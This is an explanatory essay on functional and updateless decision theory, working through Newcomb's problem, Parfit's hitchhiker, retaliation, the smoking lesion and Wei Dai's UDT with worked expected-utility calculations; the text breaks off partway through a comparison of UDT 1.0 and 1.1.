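# Functional and updateless decision theory on Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and retaliation

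## What are the three problems, and what do the standard theories say about them?

Decision theory is the study of which act an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. For decades its main dispute has been between causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends the act with the best expected effects, and evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act the agent would most like to learn she had performed. Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are rivals to both, and disagree with them most sharply about cases in which someone else can predict what the agent will do.

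In Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and the problem of retaliating against an attacker, another party predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction before she chooses. Once he has acted, one of her options plainly leaves her better off than the other. But he treats her badly if he expects her to take that option. So the act that looks best at the moment of choice belongs to a policy that does badly. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make.

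### The problems and their payoffs

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe this version in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that sets out FDT. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the million in box B if and only if he predicted that the agent would take only box B. He has since left. The agent can take box B alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

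| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people divide nearly evenly over which choice it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, where 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

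The hitchhiker problem comes from a story in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert and that he manages to stop the only other driver. He promises this stranger a great reward for a lift home, but he can pay only when they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so both he and the stranger know that he would not pay, and he is left in the desert for the night. Parfit thinks he could not decide in the desert to keep his promise, even though that decision would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

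Yudkowsky and Soares raise the stakes. Their agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will go to a cash machine there and give him $1,000. He has no way to enforce payment once they arrive, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die costs her the equivalent of $1,000,000. The question is what she should do in the city, with the rescue behind her. The sums match those in Newcomb's problem: a thousand dollars hang on her act, and a million hang on the other party's forecast of it. (The dollars stand for utility, that is, for how much the agent values an outcome, so nothing turns on whether a second million would please her less than the first.)

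Retaliation has its own literature, much of it about nuclear weapons. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) describes the typical situation, in which a wrongdoer is about to commit an offence that would unjustly harm someone, and a defender intends, and threatens, to retaliate if the wrongdoer goes ahead. Kavka's puzzle is moral. Retaliating could be wrong, for instance because the wrongdoer is insane or because the reprisal would hurt other people, yet intending to retaliate may be what prevents the offence.

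A simpler version leaves morality aside and counts only the victim's losses. The attacker predicts her response before deciding whether to attack. She ends with 0 if he doesn't attack, −100 if he attacks and she doesn't retaliate, and −150 if he attacks and she does. Retaliating repairs none of the damage, and the extra loss of 50 already accounts for any satisfaction she would take in revenge. Nobody else is watching, and the two will never meet again. Otherwise, retaliating might be worthwhile for the sake of her reputation, and there would be no puzzle.

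Suppose I say that I will do something unless you comply. Parfit calls this a warning if my doing it would be worse only for you, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. A victim who announces that she will strike back, though doing so would leave her 50 worse off, is making a threat in this sense, and an attacker has to ask why she would carry it out.

The victim differs from the hitchhiker in when her policy leads to a loss. A hitchhiker with a policy of paying hands over $1,000 every time the policy works, whereas a victim with a policy of retaliating loses nothing when it works, because no attack comes. She loses the 50 only if the policy fails and she retaliates. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes retaliation as great harm inflicted "for no useful purpose since it comes only after deterrence has failed".

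### Expected utility and two ways to compute it

Under both CDT and EDT, an agent should maximise expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent lists the possible states of the world, exactly one of which must be actual. The agent then multiplies the value of doing the act in each state by the probability of that state if the agent does the act, and adds up the results.

The words "if one does the act" matter because the chance of a state can depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is pointless because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He is right that not studying dominates studying, meaning that it does better in every state, but he mistakenly treats his chance of passing as the same whether he studies or not. Dominance is a safe guide only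 when the choice makes no difference to which state obtains.

What counts as making a difference? EDT answers with ordinary conditional probability. Write P for the agent's probabilities, u for utility, A for an act and S for a state, with the sum running over all the states:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

P(S | A) is the probability she would give to S on learning that she had done A. The formula therefore ranks acts by how much she would welcome the news that she had done them.

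The causal decision theorist objects that evidence is one thing and influence another. Toss a coin of unknown bias and see it land heads. That is evidence that the next toss will land heads, but the first toss does nothing to bring the second one about. Robert Stalnaker suggested in 1972 that expected utility should use the probabilities of conditionals instead, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978:

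U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A and S)

Here A > S means "if A were performed, S would obtain". When the act has no causal influence on the state, P(A > S) equals P(S), even if the act is evidence about the state. CDT has other formulations, but the differences do not affect the verdicts below. Yudkowsky and Soares use one that represents causes as arrows in a graph, sets the act to a chosen value and recalculates only the variables that the act affects.

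In both formulas, P stands for the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice, updated on everything she has seen. This updating is harmless in Newcomb's problem, because she has seen nothing that bears on what is in box B.

### Newcomb's problem under each theory

For EDT, one-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full and two-boxing is strong evidence that it is empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time,

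V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and EDT takes one box. (In their account of the EDT agent Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the upper figure, evidently a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same sum when they come to FDT.) The predictor does not have to be anything like this good. If he is equally reliable about both kinds of agent, the two values are level at an accuracy of 50.05%, and EDT one-boxes whenever he does better than that.

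An EDT agent takes only one box, provided she starts with some doubt about what she will do. Probability theory leaves P(S | A) undefined when A has probability zero, so an EDT agent who was already certain that she would take both boxes could not evaluate one-boxing, and would take both.

CDT does not need the predictor's accuracy. The contents of box B lie in the past and the agent's act cannot influence them, so let p be her probability that the box is full, whatever p may be:

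U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every value of p. A CDT agent who can follow this argument will expect to take both boxes, and a competent predictor will expect her to as well, so she typically finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000. CDT still recommends two-boxing if the predictor is infallible. Some writers hold that the choice is then simply between $1,000,000 and $1,000, but causal decision theorists reply that a one-boxer who received the million would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes.

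The two-boxer reasons much as the student did. In each column of the table she does better by taking both boxes, just as the student did better in each case by not studying. She will reply that studying causes passes, whereas one-boxing does not cause full boxes. The one-boxer will say that the relevant similarity is that the probability of the good state changes with the act in both cases. Dominance cannot settle this dispute because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, every way of imagining alternative acts has its own notion of dominance, and the two-boxer's notion assumes CDT.

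### In the city, and after the attack

EDT refuses to pay the driver, even though it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and the sums are the same. When the agent chooses, she can see that she is in the city, so the probability that she survived is 1 given either choice, and paying would only leave her $1,000 poorer. The GreaterWrong article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that paying would bring her no further good news about reaching the city, because she already knows she is there.

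A CDT agent also refuses to pay, because paying now cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. CDT and EDT disagree about Newcomb's problem only because the box is closed. If the agent could see the million inside, EDT would also recommend taking both boxes.

An agent who follows CDT or EDT and can predict that she won't pay once she reaches the city cannot sincerely promise to pay while she is in the desert. If she lies, the driver will detect it 99 times in 100 and leave her there to die.

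The victim of an attack is in the same position as the hitchhiker in the city. She already knows that the attack has happened, so her response can neither affect whether it happened nor give her evidence about it. Letting it pass leaves her at −100 and striking back leaves her at −150, so under both CDT and EDT she should let it pass. An attacker who can predict this has nothing to fear from her. Kroon concludes that, on some fairly plausible assumptions, rational agents cannot be willing to retaliate, and any deterrence policy that depends on their willingness is itself irrational.

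### Precommitment, acts and policies

An old remedy for this kind of problem is precommitment, a binding step taken in advance that fixes a later act. The hitchhiker might sign an enforceable contract to pay the driver. A country might build a machine that launches its missiles in retaliation without human approval.

A CDT agent will take such steps if she can take them early enough. Before the predictor has studied her, she will sign a contract that binds her to one-box, because signing will cause him to predict one-boxing. By CDT's formula, signing is worth $990,000 to her and not signing is worth $11,000. After he has filled the boxes, she will refuse the same contract, because it can then only cost her $1,000. In Parfit's hitchhiker, both CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to pay if they could.

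Parfit has a more violent example, which he names after the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed man breaks into a house, orders the owner to open his safe, and threatens to shoot his children one by one until he does. The owner takes a drug that makes him briefly and thoroughly irrational, then begs the man to carry out his threat. Threats and torture no longer work on the owner, so the intruder can only flee. The owner was rational to take the drug but acts irrationally under its influence. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, and uses the case to reject the principle that it cannot be irrational to act on a motive that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose.

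The causal decision theorist can make the same separation. She can agree that anyone who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, and that an agent who has failed to do so prepared badly. She will still maintain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are on the table. On her view, we judge an act by taking the circumstances as given and asking what the act adds to them, whereas we judge a policy by how things go for an agent who has it, including how other people treat her because she has it. The two sides accept each other's arithmetic but disagree about whether the merits of the policy give the agent any reason to perform the act when the moment comes.

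If they do not, the agent has to bind herself, which can be burdensome or impossible. She must see the problem coming and have some way to commit herself in advance. With retaliation, the commitment method may itself be dangerous. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, notes that forming a deterrent intention might be too risky or unlikely to succeed, and might damage relations between the parties.

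Yudkowsky and Soares also object to CDT in particular because a CDT agent, given the chance, should rewrite herself to stop following it in future problems of this kind, while still following it in any already under way. Some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that rationality can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for a procedure that its followers would choose to keep using. They propose FDT as such a procedure. An FDT agent acts as she would have bound herself to act, without needing a contract to bind her.

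## How does functional decision theory reach its choices?

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both working out 6288 + 1048. They may differ in design and they exchange no signals, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. If we imagine that the sum had a different answer, it would be strange to imagine that answer on only one display, because both machines are doing the same sum.

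Yudkowsky and Soares think of an agent's decision procedure in the same way, as a mathematical function. Its inputs are her beliefs, her goals and what she has observed, and its output is an act. A predictor who is reliably right about her must have some way of working out what that function returns. He might simulate her, or reason from notes on her character. So when an FDT agent compares her options, she does not ask what would follow if her hands took one box instead of two. She asks what would follow if this very procedure, the one she is running now, returned a different answer. The short version in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) is to choose the output that has the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which employed both Yudkowsky and Soares.)

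### Subjunctive dependence

When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. For example, if two calculators each add 6288 and 1048, both displays subjunctively depend on the sum. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and the prediction of it both depend on what her decision procedure returns.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows. A display of 7336 causes her to write 7336, and if it had shown something else, she would have written something else. But subjunctive dependence can also hold between systems with no causal link. If two species on different sides of the universe discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree.

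Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. Suppose the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, which presents an earlier form of FDT, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that shared causes, such as similar factories and a common history of engineering, don't fully explain the correlation between calculators' answers. Suppose one calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune, and both are set to multiply 678 by 987. An observer inspects each machine down to the last transistor but doesn't do the multiplication. A trustworthy source tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, so she gives each a probability of 50%.

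Someone who knows the complete starting state of both machines should put the chance that both show 669186 at 50%, because the displays will match. The usual rules for causal graphs would give 25%, because she has already taken every common cause into account and so her remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of her uncertainty about the other. She might happily pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669186, but she would not pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if it shows 669186 and the Neptunian one shows 669168.

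Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node to the graph for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. The node represents the observer's uncertainty about what follows from things she already knows, not a physical influence on the machines. This uncertainty behaves in the graph much as uncertainty about a cause would.

The argument makes a good case about belief, since a reasoner who leaves out the node will predict calculators badly. Functional decision theory goes further and holds that she should treat the node for her own decision procedure as the thing she is choosing. A causal decision theorist can accept the node but reject this further claim.

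### The formula

Both CDT and FDT use a graph and an operation called an intervention, written *do*. To intervene on a node is to set it to a chosen value, follow the arrows that lead out of it, recalculate whatever they reach and leave everything else alone. Write E for expected value, V for the utility of the outcome, a for an act and x for what the agent has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares then state the two theories like this:

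CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probabilities, and G is her graph, which for an FDT agent has arrows for logical dependence as well as causation. FDT(P, G, x) is the node for the procedure's output on inputs P, G and x. An FDT agent imagines her procedure returning a different output and traces the consequences wherever that output matters, including in other people's predictions, whereas a CDT agent imagines her body doing something different and traces the physical effects.

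Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the theory as a sum over states, which makes it easier to compare with the formulas for EDT and CDT:

U(A) = Σ P(S | do(FDT(P, G) = A)) × u(A and S)

Under all three theories, an agent should maximise expected utility. The theories differ only in the probability they assign to each state on the supposition that she does A.

An agent using the FDT formula consults a node that represents the output of the calculation she is in the middle of. This need not be circular, because she can have a variable for that output without knowing its value, just as the observer could have one for 678 × 987. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene also shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

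The theories also differ in how the agent uses observations. A CDT agent who observes x conditions her beliefs on OBS = x, which removes every state in which she would have seen something else. An FDT agent who observes x instead intervenes on the node for what her procedure returns given x. Her observation determines which node she intervenes on, but it doesn't remove any states from the calculation. So an FDT hitchhiker in the city intervenes on what her procedure returns when she finds herself in the city, and the chance that the driver rescued her can still vary with what it returns.

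(Yudkowsky and Soares actually prefer a version of FDT in which the agent picks a whole policy and not a single act, but they say that this makes no difference to the problems in their paper.)

In most everyday decisions, the agent's act correlates only with things it causes, so the three formulas give the same answer. They can give different answers when, for example, someone else has predicted the act.

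### Newcomb's problem and the psychological twin

In the FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the procedure's output to both her act and the prediction. The prediction determines what is in box B, and her act and the box's contents together determine her payoff. She has made no relevant observation, so x can be omitted.

She first sets the output to "one box". She then takes one box, and the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has probably foreseen this, so box B is full with probability 0.99. Next she sets the output to "both boxes". Because arrows run from the output to both her act and the prediction, both change, and the probability that box B is full falls to 0.01. One-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so her procedure returns "one box" and she takes one box.

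EDT gave the same figures, but an EDT agent gets the 0.99 by treating her act as evidence of what is in the box, whereas an FDT agent gets it from the arrow between her procedure and the prediction. The FDT agent's choice therefore does not depend on her prior probability of one-boxing. Unlike an EDT agent, she can evaluate an act to which she gave probability zero, because an intervention sets the node to the chosen value whatever its prior probability.

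The same reasoning applies in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which has no predictor. An agent and her psychological twin are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must either cooperate or defect, and they reason in the same way from the same considerations. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

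A CDT agent notes that her choice has no effect on her twin's and that she gains $1,000 by defecting whatever her twin does. She defects, her twin reasons the same way, and they get $1,000 each. An FDT agent sets the output of the procedure to "defect" and finds that both twins defect and get $1,000 each. She then sets it to "cooperate" and finds that both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, so she cooperates. She never considers outcomes in which the twins choose differently, because the graph has a single node for both choices.

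These calculations are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe Newcomb's predictor as having a kind of twin of the agent in his mind. An FDT agent does not always cooperate, though. Against a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with her procedure, the second arrow is missing, so she makes the same calculation as a CDT agent and defects.

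### If she is sure the box is full, why not take both?

An FDT agent who follows this argument is almost certain that she will take one box, so she is about 99% certain that the million is there. It seems she should now change her mind and take the other $1,000 as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the objection is wrong about how the agent's confidence in the box being full enters the calculation. She believes that the box is full because she believes that her procedure returns "one box". To evaluate taking both, she has to suppose that it returns "both boxes", which removes her reason for thinking the box is full. Using her graph, she then imagines a box that is probably empty, so she prefers to take one box. She thinks it makes no sense to vary her choice while holding a good prediction of it fixed, but she doesn't suppose that her choice sends a signal into the past.

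This explains why an agent who already follows FDT is not tempted by the argument, but it gives a two-boxer little reason to adopt FDT. He thinks that what matters is the box in front of the FDT agent, which she herself believes almost certainly contains a million dollars. He objects that she takes into account a situation that she believes is not actual and that is in fact impossible. A fixed function has only one output for a given input, so if hers returns "one box", there is no possible world in which it returns "both boxes" on that input.

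CDT faces the same charge of impossibility as FDT if its agent is deterministic. Only one act is open to her, yet she compares several. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any principled objection to an agent "controlling" her decision function would apply equally to a deterministic CDT agent controlling her act. Yudkowsky had drawn a finer distinction in 2010. A deliberating agent doesn't know which of the worlds she imagines are impossible, because she doesn't yet know what she will choose. But a CDT agent facing an excellent predictor imagines a world in which he is wrong about her, and she can know in advance that this won't happen.

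I think that leaves the two-boxer with a respectable position but not with the easy one he began with.

### The smoking lesion

FDT would add little if it only agreed with EDT about Newcomb's problem. The usual case against EDT is the smoking lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

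The EDT agent does not smoke, because learning that she had smoked would be terrible news. The CDT agent smokes, because smoking gives her $1,000 and does not cause cancer. Gibbard and Harper thought that this case and Newcomb's problem had the same structure, so that a consistent agent must either smoke and take both boxes or abstain and take one. They were right about EDT and CDT, since Yudkowsky and Soares can reuse their models of how these agents handle Newcomb's problem for the lesion just by changing the labels.

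They cannot do so for FDT. A lesion does not reason about the agent's procedure as a predictor does, so the arrow from the procedure to the prediction has no counterpart in the lesion case. The table gives the probabilities each kind of agent uses to compare her options in the simplest model, where everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does.

| | Chance that box B is full if she takes one box / both | Chance of escaping cancer if she abstains / smokes |
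|---|---|---|
| EDT | 99% / 1% | 99% / 1% |
| CDT | the same either way | the same either way |
| FDT | 99% / 1% | the same either way |

The full FDT calculation is more awkward, because the lesion works by changing what the agent wants. There are therefore two procedures she might be running, one that starts from a love of smoking and one that starts from a slight dislike of it, and she can't tell which is hers. Let p be the probability that she has the lesion, and let q be the probability that the smoke-disliking procedure would smoke anyway. The smoke-loving procedure then compares

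U(smoking) = p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

U(abstaining) = p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 and the $990,000 are the values of a 1% and a 99% chance of escaping cancer. The probability p is the same in both lines because her procedure's output has no bearing on whether she was born with a lesion. Smoking is therefore worth p × $1,000 more than not smoking.

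A test that does not assume FDT also separates the two cases. Nozick had challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the lesion, and Yudkowsky answered in 2010 by asking which commitments a CDT agent would make in advance. She would commit to one-boxing if she could do so early enough, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke, because that would not cause her to be healthy. (Yudkowsky's own example uses chewing gum and throat abscesses, since smoking really does cause cancer.) So the problems differ even under CDT, although a causal decision theorist can say that the difference matters only for commitments made in advance.

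Yudkowsky and Soares call the lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that it is unrealistic to make an agent uncertain about her own desires. They also think the problem is unfair to EDT. If everybody around the agent followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not correlate with the lesion. Her beliefs can be accurate only if the people around her decide differently from her and she doesn't know it.

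EDT can also be defended with the tickle defence. An agent who notices her craving for a cigarette already has evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so EDT permits it. Supporters of the defence generally accept that it also makes EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The lesion case therefore illustrates how FDT distinguishes predictors from other correlates, but it is weak evidence that EDT is wrong. Levinstein and Soares use a blackmail case against EDT instead, partly because the tickle defence does not help there.

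### Dominance

Two-boxers' favourite argument is that taking both boxes is better whether box B is full or empty. To compare what the agent did with what she might have done, they must decide what stays the same when her act changes. They keep the prediction fixed, so by this comparison a one-boxer always leaves $1,000 behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that he changes the agent's act while holding her decision function's output fixed. They compare this to imagining that a well-functioning calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If we instead hold fixed the relation between the function and the prediction, a one-boxer who switches to two boxes typically loses a million and gains a thousand. One could also define dominance using EDT's conditional probabilities, and then abstaining would "dominate" smoking in the lesion problem. Each side's dominance argument relies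 on its own theory of what an alternative act would have led to.

A case that Levinstein and Soares call Death on Olympus may give an independent reason to distrust the causal version. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death has already perfectly predicted where the man will be and decided to go there. If the man is anywhere else, he will live forever. He can stay, travel free to Aleppo, or pay 1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Immortality is worth 1,000 to him, but if he dies on Olympus he gets to talk with the gods, which is worth 1,501.

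| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

In every column both cities are better than Olympus, so causal dominance rules out the climb. But the man knows that Death will be wherever he goes, so he will get 0 in either city and 500 on the mountain. Levinstein and Soares conclude that he should climb, and that any standard version of CDT gets this wrong.

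I find the case more persuasive than Newcomb's problem, since here the man has no hope of collecting the payoffs that make the cities look better. It does not favour FDT over EDT, however, because an EDT agent also climbs. A causal decision theorist can still repeat that, wherever Death is waiting, the man would have done better in a city where Death was not.

Experiments won't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky points out that EDT, CDT and his own theory disagree about what would have followed from choices the agent did not make, and nobody observes those outcomes. He invites the causal decision theorist to try taking one box and see what happens. He also describes a test for the other side, in which an outside force that the predictor did not foresee pushes the button for one box and the agent gets nothing. Each side's test gives the result that side expects, because the two tests assume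 different ideas of what it means for the choice to have been different.

### The graph is an input

All these derivations start from a graph that somebody has already drawn, and FDT doesn't specify how to decide where the arrows go. Judea Pearl, whose causal graphs Yudkowsky and Soares use, has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. No comparable account exists for subjunctive dependence, and they call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

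Ideally, functional decision theory would not need the graph. Its formula would use an operation that takes any logical statement, true or false, and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. But nobody knows how to define such an operation. It would have to handle counterpossibles, which are conditionals with a logically impossible "if" part, such as "if this function returned something else". In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the logic alone doesn't determine which consequences to imagine.

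Yudkowsky and Soares also consider avoiding this problem by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a *different* function, which is at least possible. This doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has predicted the function she actually uses. For his prediction to match her act, she must imagine him predicting as though her actual function behaved like the substitute, which is again to suppose something impossible. Their remaining defence is that people seem to manage this kind of reasoning. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be false, and most of us can tell when someone is anticipating our behaviour.

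It is fairly obvious where the arrows go in an FDT agent's causal graph for Newcomb's problem. Murder Lesion, which Levinstein and Soares take from the philosopher James Joyce, is a harder case. The agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that gives them the courage to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. So two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion.

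Levinstein and Soares say that the causal graph should have no arrow from the lesion to FDT's output, because a function with fixed inputs always returns the same output. The lesion can only affect whether the agent follows FDT, so they suppose that it makes some people more likely to shoot or abstain automatically, whatever FDT recommends. An agent who does follow FDT has the usual one-in-five chance of having the lesion, and shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. FDT therefore recommends shooting, even though people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't. Levinstein and Soares attribute this difference to factors outside FDT's control, and add that other ways of specifying the problem could have different correct answers.

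That seems fair, but it also means the story as Joyce told it does not determine what FDT recommends. Levinstein and Soares also admit that they lack a theory of when two procedures are similar enough for one to depend on the other. They need one whenever a predictor has only a rough model of the agent. Yudkowsky lists much the same gaps in his forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and adds that CDT is no better off, since its defenders generally take their counterfactuals as given too. This is a reasonable point about the philosophical literature, although CDT can at least draw on Pearl's methods for finding causes.

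### How the theory developed

Yudkowsky and Soares list several forerunners, including the philosophers David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn. They also credit Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), from which they take a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Yudkowsky was discussing his own timeless decision theory online by 2009. He summarized it in one sentence in a forum post, saying that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she implements and of every copy or simulation of it. The programmer Wei Dai, who saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish the theory soon, wrote up an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky's long paper on timeless decision theory followed in 2010, and *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2023) later compared the theory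 with EDT and CDT using Bayesian networks.

The name "functional decision theory" reached a wider audience in 2017 through two papers. According to *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing the longer one, Yudkowsky and Soares drafted the longer paper first and shortened it after comments from philosophers. The material they cut became *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017), a paper for the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle. Levinstein and Soares published a revised version in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the longer paper for a journal, reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the editors rejected it because serious problems remained after a round of revisions.

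FDT keeps the central idea of Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, that an agent should choose the output of a computation, but it handles observations differently. MIRI says that timeless decision theory mistakenly conditioned on observations, and describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's earlier updateless theory.

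## What does updateless decision theory change?

An agent who conditions on what she has seen ignores every world in which she would have seen something else. This is usually harmless, because what she does in this world makes no difference in those. But it can leave her much worse off if someone in one of those worlds acts on a forecast of what she would do in this one. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she therefore ranks policies by the beliefs she held before the observation and follows the best one without ranking them again. She uses the observation only to determine which action the policy prescribes.

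Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov with inventing the idea together. According to the dates in *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov published a problem in March 2009 that isolates the disadvantage of updating. In August, Dai published a decision procedure that solves it, though he did not yet call it UDT.

### An agent that is a program

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y. "Run S" doesn't answer which Y to return, because the question is what S should be.

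Dai treats the world as a program that calls the agent, S, as a subroutine. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y and continues from there. The choice also affects any program that calls a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S. A predictor's accurate model of the agent is such a subroutine, so predictions need no special treatment.

The algorithm may not know which program is its world, so it has a list of candidates. Let E be a complete account of how all of them run, and u(E) the value of their running that way. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out Dai's rule more formally. On input X, return the Y that maximises

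EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × u(E)

Here the sum runs over all the possible accounts, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on X. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and does not explain how to build one. FDT also lacks a method for constructing its graph.

The sum includes programs in which X never occurs. If a program never calls S with X, and does not depend in any other way on what S would return for X, it contributes the same amount whatever Y is. It then has no effect on the comparison, even though its probability has not been set to zero.

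### Learning without updating

An agent who keeps her old probabilities can still learn from what she sees. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states the probability of red, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that appears. Her policy is a rule that assigns a prediction to every possible history of draws. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls is to state the proportion of red among those that remain. She says 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two red balls. Ordinary updating would give the same probabilities, but she could have written down the whole rule before the first draw.

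It is easy to see when the two methods must agree. Take one observation x, let a be the act her policy assigns to it, and hold the rest of the policy fixed. The policy's expected utility splits into two parts:

EU = P(x) × E(u | x, a) + P(not x) × E(u | not x)

If her choice a affects neither the chance of observing x nor anything that happens in worlds where she doesn't observe it, then only E(u | x, a) varies with a, and an updating agent maximises that quantity. In the urn problem, the prediction she makes after a red ball affects her score only in the orders that begin with red, so updating gives the same answer with less work.

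Predictors can break either condition. In Parfit's hitchhiker, P(x) varies with a, because the agent's chance of reaching the city depends on what she would do there. In Nesov's problem, P(x) stays fixed, but a affects the worlds in which the agent does not observe x.

### One act at a time, or a whole policy

Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses the best output for the input it has actually received. He had assumed that this would produce the best overall policy, but in February 2010 he published an apparent counterexample and a correction, UDT 1.1.

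Suppose someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must pick A or B without communicating. If they pick different letters, they get $10 each. Otherwise they get nothing. Copy 1, following UDT 1.0, considers what would happen if its program returned A on the input "1". The result depends on what the program returns on the input "2", which this choice does not determine. If copy 1 thinks the other copy is equally likely to pick either letter, the expected total winnings are $10 whether it picks A or B. It breaks the tie alphabetically and picks A. The other copy reasons the same way and also picks A, so neither is paid.

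UDT 1.1 sets the input aside at first and compares the four possible policies.

| Policy | Total winnings |
|---|---|
| Pick A whatever the number | $0 |
| Pick A if number 1, B if number 2 | $20 |
| Pick B if number 1, A if number 2 | $20 |
| Pick B whatever the number | $0 |

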